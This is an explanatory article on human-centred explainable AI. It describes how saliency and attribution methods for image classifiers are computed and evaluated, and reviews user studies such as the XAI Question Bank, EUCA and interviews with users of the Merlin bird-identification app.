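# Human-centred explainable AI: frameworks built on saliency maps and user studies

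## How saliency maps are computed and how explanations are tested on people

A saliency map, or heatmap, shows how much each part of one input contributed to a machine-learning model's output. In a photograph, the parts are pixels or patches of pixels, and the map is usually a coloured overlay with warm colours on the regions that contributed most. In a text, the parts are words, and the map appears as highlighting. The map displays scores from an attribution method, an algorithm that takes a model and one input and returns a number for each part of that input.

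Human-centred explainable AI is research that designs and judges explanations by what a given person needs and can do with them. Finding out whether a heatmap helps anybody takes experiments on people. The answer also depends on what the heatmap contains. The common attribution methods compute different quantities but display them in much the same colours, so the difference is easy to miss.

### From a class score to a heatmap

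An image classifier might sort photographs into a thousand kinds of object. Its input x is a list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue. The network passes these numbers through many layers of simple units, computes a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. S(x) is the score for the class of interest, such as "gazelle". A saliency map is meant to show which pixels mattered for S(x).

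For a linear model this is easy. If S(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, the weight wᵢ shows how strongly pixel i pulls on the score. A deep network is far from linear, but close to one particular image a linear function approximates it well, in the way that a short stretch of a curve looks straight. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, built their saliency maps on this approximation. Its weights are the partial derivatives of the score, which together form the gradient:

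gᵢ(x) = ∂S(x)/∂xᵢ

Each derivative measures how fast the score would change if pixel i became slightly brighter. One backward pass through the network computes all the derivatives. To turn them into an image, Simonyan and colleagues dropped the signs and kept the largest of the three colour-channel derivatives at each pixel.

Plain gradient maps look noisy, with bright specks strewn over the image. Perhaps the network really does depend on scattered pixels. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected something duller, namely that the derivatives jump about at a very small scale. They shifted an image by an amount no eye could detect and followed the derivative at a single pixel; it swung widely, although the classifier went on giving the right label throughout. Their remedy is to add random noise to the image n times, compute a gradient map for each noisy copy, and average:

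SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σ g(x + noise)

The noise comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The maps looked best when σ was 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. Smilkov and colleagues chose these settings by eye because they had no correct map to compare against.

Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value, xᵢ · ∂S(x)/∂xᵢ. The idea comes from linear models, where this product is wᵢxᵢ, exactly the amount that feature i adds to the score. Multiplying by the input also makes the map sharper, though some of that sharpness comes from the photograph itself. If black has the value 0, black pixels always get 0 in the map, so the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

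Both methods run into saturation. Once a network has enough evidence for a class, further evidence may leave the score where it is, and the gradient is then zero just where the evidence is strongest. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with this by looking at more than one point. Their method, Integrated Gradients, needs a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information (for photographs, usually a black image). One moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real image, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the total change in the pixel:

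IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the integral. The attributions add up to S(x) − S(x′), the difference between the image's score and the baseline's, a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the method from axioms, including sensitivity and implementation invariance. Sensitivity, which plain gradients violate, requires that if the input and baseline differ in a single feature and produce different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero attribution. Implementation invariance requires equal attributions for any two networks that compute the same function, even if they are implemented differently.

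Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) breaks that second requirement. It starts with the class score at the output and hands it back layer by layer. Each unit j splits its share, rⱼ, among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each one supplied:

rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the activation of unit i times the weight of its connection to j, and zⱼ is the total input to j. A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) reported in *Not Just a Black Box* that this rule reduces to gradient times input for piecewise linear units. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that the two methods give the same result whenever all the network's nonlinear units are ReLUs, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative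 ones into zero. This form of LRP is therefore equivalent to gradient times input in many image classifiers.

*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced Guided Backpropagation, which changes the backward pass. At every ReLU, it discards any negative signal coming back from the layer above, as well as the signals that an ordinary gradient would block. The resulting maps are very sharp, but they are no longer the gradient of the score, and features that count against the class can be missing from them.

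A more direct approach is to cover something up and watch. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. For a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the top label became "tennis ball". The attribution of a patch in this method, occlusion, is the plain difference

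S(x) − S(x with the patch covered)

which has the merit of being a real change in the model's output. The price is one run of the model per position, and a dependence on the size of the square: Ancona and colleagues got maps centred on the main subject only with the larger patches.

Grad-CAM works at a coarser grain. A convolutional network scans the image with small filters, and each filter k produces a feature map Aᵏ, a grid that records where in the image its pattern occurs. In the last convolutional layer these grids still have a spatial layout (14 by 14 cells in some well-known networks) and respond to fairly high-level things such as parts of objects. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, first compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of every grid. They average it over the Z cells of each grid to obtain one weight per filter, and then add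 up the weighted grids, setting negative totals to zero:

αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

Grad-CAM = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

A Grad-CAM map looks like a soft coloured blob when enlarged to the size of the photograph. Grad-CAM generalises the older class activation map, which for one family of networks comes from reordering the sums in the class score. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged map by a Guided Backpropagation map to recover fine detail.

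All of these except occlusion need access to the inside of the network. LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needs only its outputs. An algorithm first cuts the image into superpixels, contiguous patches of similar pixels. LIME then makes many copies of the image with random superpixels greyed out, runs the model on each copy, and fits a small linear model g that predicts the output f from the list of superpixels still present. The fit minimises

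Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

where z is an altered copy, z′ is its list of ones and zeros (present or greyed out), π(z) is a weight that shrinks as the copy grows less like the original, and Ω(g) limits the number of superpixels in the answer, for example to ten. The coefficients of g are the attributions. With words in place of superpixels the same recipe works on text. Ribeiro and colleagues are frank about what it cannot do. If a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", no set of present and absent patches will explain that.

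SHAP borrows from game theory, where the Shapley value divides the proceeds of joint work among the players. Let the features join one at a time, note how much the output changes when feature i arrives, and average over every possible order of arrival:

φᵢ = Σ |T|! (M − |T| − 1)! / M! · (f(T with i) − f(T))

M is the number of features, and the sum runs over all sets T of features that leave out i. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed that among explanations that give each feature one number and add the numbers up, only this one satisfies all three of the following conditions. The numbers must sum to the model's output, absent features must get zero, and a feature's number must not fall when its contribution grows. Exact computation takes on the order of 2ᴹ evaluations, so the paper's Kernel SHAP method approximates the values by running LIME's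 regression with different weights.

### A worked example

The differences are easiest to appreciate on a function small enough to do by hand. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a tiny network that computes, in effect,

f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

The function f can be read as a detector with two pieces of evidence, either of which is enough to trigger it, so f(0,0) = 0, while f(1,0), f(0,1) and f(1,1) all equal 1. If the input is (1,1) and the baseline is (0,0), how important is each feature?

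- Gradient. Near (1,1) the sum is about 2, well past the ceiling, so f is flat there and both derivatives are zero. The attribution is (0,0), and multiplying by the input leaves it at (0,0).
- Occlusion, one feature at a time. Setting x₁ to 0 gives f(1,1) − f(0,1) = 1 − 1 = 0, and the same holds for x₂. Again (0,0).
- Integrated Gradients. The straight path runs through the points (α,α), where f = min(1, 2α). Up to α = ½ each derivative is 1, and beyond it each is 0, so the average is ½. Multiplying by the change in each feature, 1 − 0, gives (0.5, 0.5). The two halves add up to 1, which is f(1,1) − f(0,0).

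All three calculations are correct. Slightly changing either feature would not alter the output, so the gradient is zero. Removing either feature alone would not alter it either, because the other one suffices. Together, the two features raised the output from 0 to 1, with equal shares. Heatmaps of the first two results would be blank. "Importance" can mean any of the three, and a person looking at a heatmap cannot tell from the colours which one it shows.

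SmoothGrad with σ = 0.2 gives about 0.0002 per feature, since the noise almost never pushes the sum below 1. Shapley values give (0.5, 0.5) because the feature added first gets the whole point, and each is first half the time. For LIME, suppose a copy that lacks one feature has weight a relative to the original, and a copy that lacks both has weight a², as LIME's exponential weighting gives for ordinary distance. A linear fit with an intercept then assigns each feature a/(1 + a), which is 0.27 for a kernel width of 1. A very narrow kernel moves this value to 0, the same result as occlusion, and a very wide one moves it to 0.5, the same result as Integrated Gradients. LIME's explanation therefore depends on a setting that the viewer never learns about.

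Integrated Gradients and Shapley values also disagree sometimes. For min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1,3), Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to x₁, because x₁ is smaller and so determines the output, while the Shapley method splits the credit evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

Ancona and colleagues distinguish local from global attribution with an example from finance. Suppose a person's capital in ten years will be 1.05 times the amount put into one investment plus 10 times the amount put into another. A local attribution shows where to put the next dollar, and it favours the second investment, which returns nearly ten times as much per dollar. A global attribution shows how much each investment contributes to the final sum. If the person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first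 contributes $105,000 and the second $10,000, so the ranking reverses. The global attribution is the local one multiplied by the input. Ancona and colleagues also proved that gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, LRP and single-feature occlusion give the same result for a linear model. The methods differ when features interact or saturate, which happens in most networks that people would want explained.

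### Scoring maps without people

Researchers have mostly tried to rank the many available methods by faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what drives the model's output. Faithfulness differs from plausibility, which is how reasonable the explanation looks to a person.

The most common faithfulness metric is the deletion test. Researchers rank the pixels by attribution, remove them from highest to lowest, and plot the class score as it falls. A steep early fall is evidence that the map is faithful. Ancona and colleagues ran a version of this test on a network that reads handwritten digits. For an image of a zero, Integrated Gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle, which seems reasonable because a zero has an empty middle, but occlusion did not. Removing the pixels that occlusion ranked highest had the larger effect at first, but after about 20 pixels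 Integrated Gradients had the larger effect, so which method did better depended on how many pixels were removed.

Occlusion is accurate about single features but can miss what several do jointly. Ancona and colleagues formalised this as sensitivity-n, a property that holds when the attributions for every set of n features add up to the change in output when all n are removed together. In the worked example, removing both features lowers f by 1, but their occlusion scores sum to 0. Removing one feature changes nothing, but Integrated Gradients gives that feature 0.5. Occlusion satisfies the property for n = 1 and Integrated Gradients satisfies it for the full set of features. None of the methods they analysed can satisfy it for every n unless the model behaves linearly, because one number per pixel is too little to record how pixels interact.

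A photograph with pixels removed is also unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the score may drop for that reason, not because the missing pixels were important.

The other popular test checks how well the bright part of a map fits the boxes that people have drawn around objects in large photograph collections. Selvaraju and colleagues kept the cells above 15 per cent of a Grad-CAM map's maximum, drew a box around the largest connected region, and compared it with the human-drawn box. On the ImageNet collection, the box for the top prediction was wrong 56.5 per cent of the time, against 61.1 per cent for plain gradients on the same network. A simpler variant, the Pointing Game, counts a hit when the brightest point lies on the object.

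Overlap with the regions people mark as important is hard to defend as a measure of faithfulness. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a faithful map will highlight the snow and score lower than an unfaithful map that outlines the dog. Overlap measures plausibility, which coincides with faithfulness only where the model uses the same features people do.

### The model-randomization test

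Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed checking whether a map depends on the model at all. A map that would look the same for an untrained network cannot explain what the network learned in training. Passing this check does not establish that the map is right.

The model-randomization test compares a trained network's saliency map with the map computed after its learned weights are replaced with random ones. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights cumulatively, from the output layer down to the input, and also one layer at a time. They compared the maps by rank correlation (with and without the signs of the scores) and by two measures of image similarity. A companion test keeps the same architecture but trains the network on scrambled labels. Their network memorised these labels with more than 95 per cent accuracy on the training images,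 but a network trained this way learns nothing about the real link between pictures and classes, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed almost the same however much of the network Adebayo and colleagues randomized. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. Their signed rank correlation with the original maps dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, yet the outline of the bird in the test photograph remained visible through several rounds of randomization, presumably because both methods multiply by the input and so carry the photograph's structure into the map. Adebayo and colleagues also found that the maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, which uses no model or training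 data. An analyst who relied on visual inspection could therefore have accepted maps from a network that had learned nothing.

This result badly damaged Guided Backpropagation's reputation, and some of that damage may be undeserved. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images had confounded the test. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so the correct map highlights the digit, and a random network's map may well highlight it too because the image contains nothing else to highlight. The two maps can then agree without the method being at fault.

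So they built tasks in which the relevant part of the image was not one that a random network would tend to favour. In one, half the digits lacked their lower half, and the network had to detect which ones. In another, a digit might appear with a rectangle or a circle, and they trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. In a third, each image showed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. On these tasks, the Guided Backpropagation maps differed clearly from those of a random network and highlighted the correct object, as did the plain gradient maps.

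Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation must depend on the model, but argue that the test's result depends on the task, and that with suitable tasks it no longer separates the methods. Their evidence is small in scale (two methods, simple tasks, and example maps instead of similarity scores), and it does not overturn the original observation. On ordinary single-object photographs, which are what most users look at, a Guided Backpropagation map is nearly the same with or without a trained model. It seems fair to treat a failure as a warning about a method on a given kind of image, and to read very little into a pass. Some papers conclude more than this. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the layer-by-layer test to a newer kind of network and takes the low similarity as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model uses, but low similarity shows only that the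 map depends on the weights. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) concludes from the test that the failing methods cannot effectively help users understand a model, although the test involved no users.

### What "human-centred" adds

Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, in *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), sorted evaluations into three levels by their distance from real use. Application-grounded evaluation tests practitioners on their actual work. For example, radiologists diagnose scans with and without heatmaps, and the experimenter counts their errors. Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks that lay people can do. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict a model's output, or work out what would have to change to produce a different output. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal property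 as a proxy for the quality of the explanation, without human participants. Deletion tests, overlap scores and the randomization test are all functionally grounded.

Each step away from real use makes an experiment cheaper but adds an assumption. Researchers who choose an attribution method by its deletion score assume that a more faithful map will leave viewers better informed, and those who test it on lay people with pictures of birds assume that the result will carry over to the clinic. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought functional evaluation most appropriate for kinds of explanation that experiments on people had already validated. Much of the field has instead started with functional evaluation, which is understandable. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) note in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* that user studies are expensive, scale badly and are open to participants' biases, and that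 some researchers have hoped mathematical metrics could partly replace them.

Subjective measures in user studies record what users say, usually through questionnaires on trust and satisfaction. Kares and colleagues use a definition of trust from organisational research: a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that it will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor it. Satisfaction includes how well users *feel* they understand the system. A single question, such as "which map do you trust more?", captures little more than a rough preference.

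Objective measures record what users can do. The most common is simulatability, which is how well a person can predict the model's output on new inputs. The reasoning is that anyone who understands a system should be able to anticipate its output. Participants might look at a photograph and predict the classifier's label, or whether that label will be correct, or they might estimate what percentage of images in a class it will label correctly. If they see the heatmap for the image they have to predict, a bright patch on a dog may reveal the label, in which case a good result doesn't show that they have learned how the classifier works. The study also needs a comparison group without maps, since people can often guess a classifier's output from the picture alone.

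Other objective measures concern decisions made with the model's help. The most obvious is accuracy on the joint task, which can mislead because a participant who accepts every output of a classifier that is right 80 per cent of the time scores 80 per cent without looking at a heatmap. Experimenters therefore also look separately at the cases where the model is wrong. Accepting a wrong output is over-reliance, and an explanation can increase it even while every rating of trust and satisfaction rises. Subjective, objective and mathematical measures can disagree, as they did when Kares and colleagues applied them to the same three attribution methods.

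Explanations can also serve as probes, in two senses. In the first, they are used to find out what a model relies on. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a text classifier that distinguished posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94 per cent accuracy. LIME highlighted the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. The researchers could not have learned this from the accuracy figure. A map used this way needs to be faithful to the model, and the impression it makes on the reader is secondary.

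In a probe of users, a researcher shows an explanation to people who have some use for the model, then studies which parts they rely on or ignore and what they still want to know. The heatmap does not have to be faithful to the model, and can even be a mock-up that no attribution method produced, because the findings are about the people.

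## Using explanations as probes to find out what users need

*Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability research, includes a survey of 43 people in the field. Of these, 46.5 per cent had picked their explanation method because it was popular, 20.9 per cent had not known which one to choose, and 41.9 per cent had found the results hard to understand or to explain to end users. End users who have never seen an explanation of a classifier's output have little idea what to ask for, so researchers find out what they want by giving them example explanations to react to.

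### A bank of questions

*Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) bases its explainable AI (XAI) Question Bank on the idea that if an explanation answers a question, writing down that question describes what the user needs.

Liao and colleagues started from the algorithms. They used existing surveys of explainable AI to list the forms in which explanations reach a user, regardless of how each algorithm computes them, and then worked out which questions each form could answer. Four types of question (How, Why, Why not and What if) came from earlier research on software that adapts to its user's surroundings. They added two more based on the methods, *How to be that* (what would have to change for this input to get a different output) and *How to still be this* (what could change without altering the output). The last three categories cover the model's training data (Input), Output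 and Performance, for a total of nine.

| Form of explanation | Questions it can answer |
|---|---|
| Weights of features across the whole model | How |
| Decision tree or rules that imitate the whole model | How, Why, Why not, What if |
| Saliency map or other feature importance for one prediction | Why |
| Rule that covers one prediction | Why, How to still be this |
| Plot of the output as one feature changes | What if, How to be that, How to still be this |
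| Features whose change would alter the prediction | Why, Why not, How to be that |
| Similar or typical examples with the same prediction | Why, How to still be this |
| Nearly identical example with a different prediction | Why, Why not, How to be that |

Some of these entries are only partly true. For example, a decision tree that imitates a whole model can answer Why for many inputs, but may not cover the one the user is asking about. The saliency map's single entry is imprecise because the table doesn't distinguish between attribution methods. A gradient map and Integrated Gradients gave different results for the function min(1, x₁ + x₂), but both would count as answers to Why in the table.

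Liao and colleagues then interviewed 20 people at IBM, mostly designers and user-experience researchers, who worked on AI products for tasks such as clinical decisions and supply-chain management. Each interview took 45 to 60 minutes. The practitioner chose a product whose users they knew well and listed as many questions as possible that those users would ask about the AI. The interviewer went through the question cards only after that. There were six cards, because the researchers had merged Why with Why not, and What if with the two How-to types. A blank card was added for anything missing. For each card, the practitioner said whether users had asked such questions or might ask them. Those who had time left sorted the cards by priority.

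The interviews yielded 170 user questions, of which 124 (73 per cent) fell under one of the nine categories. Of the other 46, 22 were too specific to one product to generalise. The remaining 24 concerned topics such as how the system changes over time, what a term means and other people's experiences with the product. The coverage is respectable but slightly overstated, because a question counted as covered if it fitted a category, even when it matched none of the bank's sample questions.

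Why and Why not questions often ranked highest in priority, and practitioners reported them for every product. They tended to arise after a surprising result, and a surprised user has another result in mind. Practitioners found that the available methods did not answer these questions well. One who worked with text said that highlighting the keywords behind a prediction could not explain an error and made it look stranger. Another had tried LIME on sales forecasts. It could attribute a poor forecast to a garment's boot cut, but she still wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have done better.

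Performance repeatedly came last, which surprised the researchers. Practitioners doubted that an accuracy figure would mean much to lay users or change what they did. The What if card also did poorly, with only three user questions, but when practitioners considered it they thought of several uses, such as letting supply-chain managers test different scenarios. It is hard to tell whether the card revealed an existing need or led practitioners to imagine one.

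As Liao and colleagues acknowledge, this evidence comes from designers' accounts of users, at one company and mostly about products for high-stakes work. *Patient-Centred Explainability in IVF Outcome Prediction* (2025) applied the question bank to what users themselves had written. The study sorted survey feedback on OPIS, a tool that predicts the outcome of IVF treatment, into the bank's categories and added new ones where the feedback did not fit. Some questions fitted well, such as how to read the predicted percentages. But users mostly asked about the tool's design and features, including problems with viewing it on a particular device, which the bank does not cover. One of the IBM practitioners had similarly said that users were often uncertain about the "huge wrapper" around the model, such as what to do with an output and how to combine it with other tools and processes.

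### A pack of cards

Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *EUCA*, put explanations in front of lay people instead of questions in front of designers. EUCA stands for End-User-Centered explainable AI. Jin and colleagues went through the technical literature and kept the forms of explanation that a person can read without knowing anything about machine learning. They ended up with twelve:

- Features: *feature attribution* (how much each feature contributed, which for an image usually means a saliency map), *feature shape* (a curve of the prediction against one feature) and *feature interaction* (the joint effect of two or more features).
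- Examples: a *similar example* resembles the input, whatever its prediction; a *typical example* is representative of the predicted class; a *counterfactual example* resembles the input but gets a different prediction.
- Rules: *decision rules* in if–then form, and a *decision tree*.
- Supplementary information: the input, the output with its certainty, the model's performance, and the training dataset.

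For each form, they drew cards to suit four imaginary tasks, in which a person uses AI to price a house for sale, checks their risk of diabetes, decides whether to buy a self-driving car, or prepares for a biology exam with a bird-recognition tool. The features and numbers on the cards were plausible placeholders, not output from a model.

The study recruited its 32 participants from Greater Vancouver, mostly through posters in libraries and community centres. They were 19 to 73 years old, and none had a technical background in AI. Sessions averaged 67 minutes. In the first round, the researcher told the story of a task and gave the participant a reason to want an explanation, such as a prediction that contradicted their own belief or a wish to lower a predicted risk. The study used eleven such goals, though not every goal applied to every task. The participant said whether an explanation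 was necessary and what it should contain. In the second round, participants received the cards. For each goal, they picked the most useful cards, ranked and combined them, and explained their choices. They could also alter cards or sketch new ones.

Every participant understood feature attribution immediately, and it was among the chosen cards in 143 of 248 responses. People liked to compare the model's main features with the ones they would have used themselves, which is a sensible way to check a prediction. But some misread the explanation when they wanted to change the outcome. In the diabetes task, one participant saw that body weight had a longer bar than exercise and concluded that changing their diet would be better than going to the gym every day. Another decided to focus on blood sugar and ignore caloric intake, although the two are related. The bars show how much each feature contributed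 to a prediction, and a model can predict well from correlations alone, so a longer bar doesn't show that changing that feature would affect the outcome more. Jin and colleagues recommend that designers warn users about this.

Similar examples were also easy to understand, since people often judge by comparison. One 33-year-old who had not expected to get diabetes was shaken by the record of someone who sounded similar and had it. But similar cases with different predictions confused participants, who had to find the relevant similarities on their own. Most people mistook typical examples for additional similar ones and missed their purpose.

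Opinions on counterfactual examples depended on the task. One participant called the counterfactual card the only one worth choosing when the goal was to raise the price of a house. In the bird task, the card could show the difference between two species, although one participant feared it would "make me remember the wrong thing". Some participants misread the card. It highlights the features that would have to change, but to an untrained eye it looks like an attribution card, which highlights the features that mattered.

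Participants thought that decision rules read like human explanations and would be useful for telling family or writing a report. Rules lose this advantage as they get longer, but short ones can be too vague because many birds have, for example, thin bills and short tails. A few participants mistook the rules for instructions entered by programmers. Decision trees were good for telling similar cases apart, but even a tree with two features and two layers confused several people.

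Participants' complaints about examples and rules were mostly about difficulties they noticed, such as too many choices or too much text. They did not notice the main problem with attribution, which was that the bars can be misread as causes. Someone who misreads them this way finds the card perfectly clear and ranks it highly, so the misreading partly inflates attribution's ranking.

### Starting from needs or from algorithms

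Jin and colleagues argue that designing a product from users' requirements relies on engineers being able to build more or less whatever the designer specifies. With AI they often cannot, because no algorithm does the job or nobody has the training data, and designers may learn this late. Jin and colleagues cite a clinical decision-support project in which a design based on users' requirements turned out to be technically unachievable. They instead start with explanations that existing algorithms can produce, keep the ones that lay people can read, and let users assemble a paper prototype before anyone writes code. Each form of explanation comes with a list of algorithms that generate it.

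They criticise question-led frameworks, including the Question Bank, for going directly from a user's question to a type of explanation. Users get no say in the solution until somebody has designed or even built it, and by then the team is reluctant to throw it away. They also object that a fixed list of questions excludes any need that isn't on it, and that Liao and colleagues offered no evidence that the methods in their table answer the questions beside them.

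The objection about late feedback seems the strongest. A designer who uses the table to answer a "Why not" question with a counterfactual example would not learn that lay people mistake it for an attribution. Liao and colleagues did suggest sorting the question cards with real users, and described their table as "perhaps over-simplified", but sorting questions does not show how people will interpret the answers. The criticism about technical feasibility is less fair. Jin and colleagues present the Question Bank as a framework based only on users' requirements, whereas Liao and colleagues derived their questions from available algorithms so that the questions would have answers. EUCA's pack is also a fixed list, though it includes blank cards. Jin and colleagues did not show that their explanations work, either. In 231 of 279 responses (83 per cent), participants found that their chosen cards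 would serve the goal, but they were imagining themselves in a fictional situation.

*How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?* (Klünder, 2025) offers evidence on whether a ready-made list narrows what people ask for. The study collected explanation needs for a personnel-management program at a German IT consultancy. The program had no AI, and the list was a different taxonomy, with categories such as interaction and system behaviour. Nine interviewees saw the taxonomy at the start and named 11.67 distinct needs each on average. Nine others first spoke freely, naming 10.67, and reached 14.78 after the interviewer showed them the taxonomy. Their interviews took longer, about 16 minutes against 12, but still produced more needs per person-hour (11.5 against 10.1). With nine people per group, the difference could be due to who happened to be in each, and counting needs does not show which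 ones matter. Still, the result favours asking open questions first and showing the list second, as both Liao and Jin and their colleagues had done.

### Mock-ups in a bird app

Fictional tasks and second-hand reports do not establish what people want from an AI product they actually use. In *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a phone app with over a million downloads that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. They chose participants with varied knowledge of birds and AI. Seven knew little about birds, and seven had birded for many years or worked with birds. Five used, studied or developed AI in their daily lives, while seven knew almost nothing about it. The video interviews took place in July and August 2022 and lasted about an hour each.

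Interest expressed in a survey is weak evidence that users need an explanation. After some open questions, Kim and colleagues gave participants a survey based on the Question Bank's nine categories, plus one on transparency. For every question, most or all participants either had a good idea of the answer or were curious to know more. But when the interviewers asked how much trouble they would take to find out, many would not go "tremendously out of my way", as one put it, and another preferred not to "ruin the mystique". Only three participants who developed AI systems and three with an unusual passion for birds had a strong interest. Klünder notes that people tend to say yes when asked whether they need an explanation, because they lose nothing by saying yes.

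When asked how they actually used the app, participants expressed more practical wishes. They wanted to know what Merlin is good and bad at, and some had already tested it with imitations of birdsong. They wanted more detail in the output, such as a mark showing where in a recording the app detected a given species. Eight asked for a display of the app's confidence. The IBM practitioners had repeatedly dismissed confidence scores, saying that users don't know what to do with them, and some EUCA participants did struggle to understand them. Birders can use such a score because they check the identification against the bird anyway. A designer's general impression of users may therefore not hold for every product.

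The mock-ups came last. Kim and colleagues had no access to Merlin's models, and told participants so. They took three identifications that the app had really made and designed four explanations for each:

- a heatmap with the important regions in red, in the style of methods such as Grad-CAM;
- examples, meaning training photographs that the model supposedly found most similar to the input;
- concepts, a list of attributes such as "long beak" with positive or negative scores that add up to a total;
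- prototypes, which box several parts of the photograph and match each to a part of a training photograph.

One of the three identifications was correct. In another, Merlin had labelled a Marsh Wren as a House Wren, which even experienced birders could do, and the third was a mistake no person would make.

Heatmaps divided participants more than the other explanations did. Some found them fun, attractive and quick to read. Others hated them ("I hate those things"), and one felt that a heatmap should be about the weather. Ten of the 20 complained that the maps were too coarse or uninformative, often in nearly the same words: "It's just highlighting the bird." Birders tell species apart by a few field marks, so a red blob over the whole bird is no use to them. Three participants felt that the maps didn't explain why, because they could see that a region was important but not what about it was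 important. Two pointed out that a heatmap would not help them do anything differently next time.

Examples were easy to follow, but many participants found them redundant because Merlin already shows photographs of the species it proposes. Participants liked that concepts break an identification down into parts, much as birders do when teaching each other, but some disliked the numbers, and the vocabulary was too crude. The mock-up used "white body" where birders would talk about wingbars and rumps. Prototypes were the favourite, with 14 participants choosing them. They also explain an identification part by part, but without the numbers, and they show where each part is in the user's own photograph. The objections to them were minor, such as that the boxes cluttered a small screen and that some prototypes showed feet, which rarely distinguish one bird from another.

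Seven participants would use the explanations to decide when to believe the app, which is the use researchers usually have in mind. Fourteen wanted to learn from them how to identify birds on their own. Four hoped to learn how to take pictures that Merlin could handle better, and one of these already avoided blurred shots, photographed birds in profile and raised the contrast before uploading. Three participants with a background in AI wanted to help the developers by correcting the explanations, for instance by tapping on a box that contained no part of the bird. The quotation in the paper's title refers to this wish to collaborate. Heatmaps serve most of these purposes poorly, but what users want from explanations depends on the product. People who use Merlin generally know less about birds than the app does and want to learn more, whereas few people would want to learn how to recognise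 faces from the program that unlocks their phone.

Later work has responded to some of the complaints. In their literature review, *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) note that most explanations are still static, although researchers increasingly try out interactive ones. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) tries out interactive heatmap, concept and prototype explanations, also using photographs of birds. When the user hovers over a heatmap, a dot marks the nearest part of the bird and a box below names it. Six drop-down menus let the user edit the bird and see how the prediction and explanation change. With these additions, a heatmap can help answer both Why and What if questions, which the Question Bank's table assigns to separate methods.

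### One birder's question under both frameworks

Suppose a beginner photographs a Marsh Wren and gets the answer "House Wren". A friend tells the beginner that this is wrong, and the beginner wants to know how to tell the two apart. The Marsh Wren has a white eyebrow that the House Wren lacks.

A designer using the Question Bank would start by classifying the question. "Why didn't it say Marsh Wren?" is a Why not question. For this type, the table lists features whose change would alter the prediction, or a counterfactual example, such as a very similar photograph that Merlin does label as a Marsh Wren. Rules or a tree that imitates the whole model might also work, but saliency maps are not listed. The designer then takes this shortlist to a data scientist, and together they choose an algorithm. But the beginner could just as naturally have asked "Why did it say House Wren?", for which the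 list includes saliency maps, and the counterfactual example is only one of several candidates. A third question, "What should I have done to get Marsh Wren?", belongs to How to be that. Ma (2024), in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, observes that researchers often conflate this type with Why not, although the two call for different explanations. A contrast with the Marsh Wren would teach the beginner about eyebrows, while an answer to How to be that might concern the photograph and recommend a sharper picture of the head.

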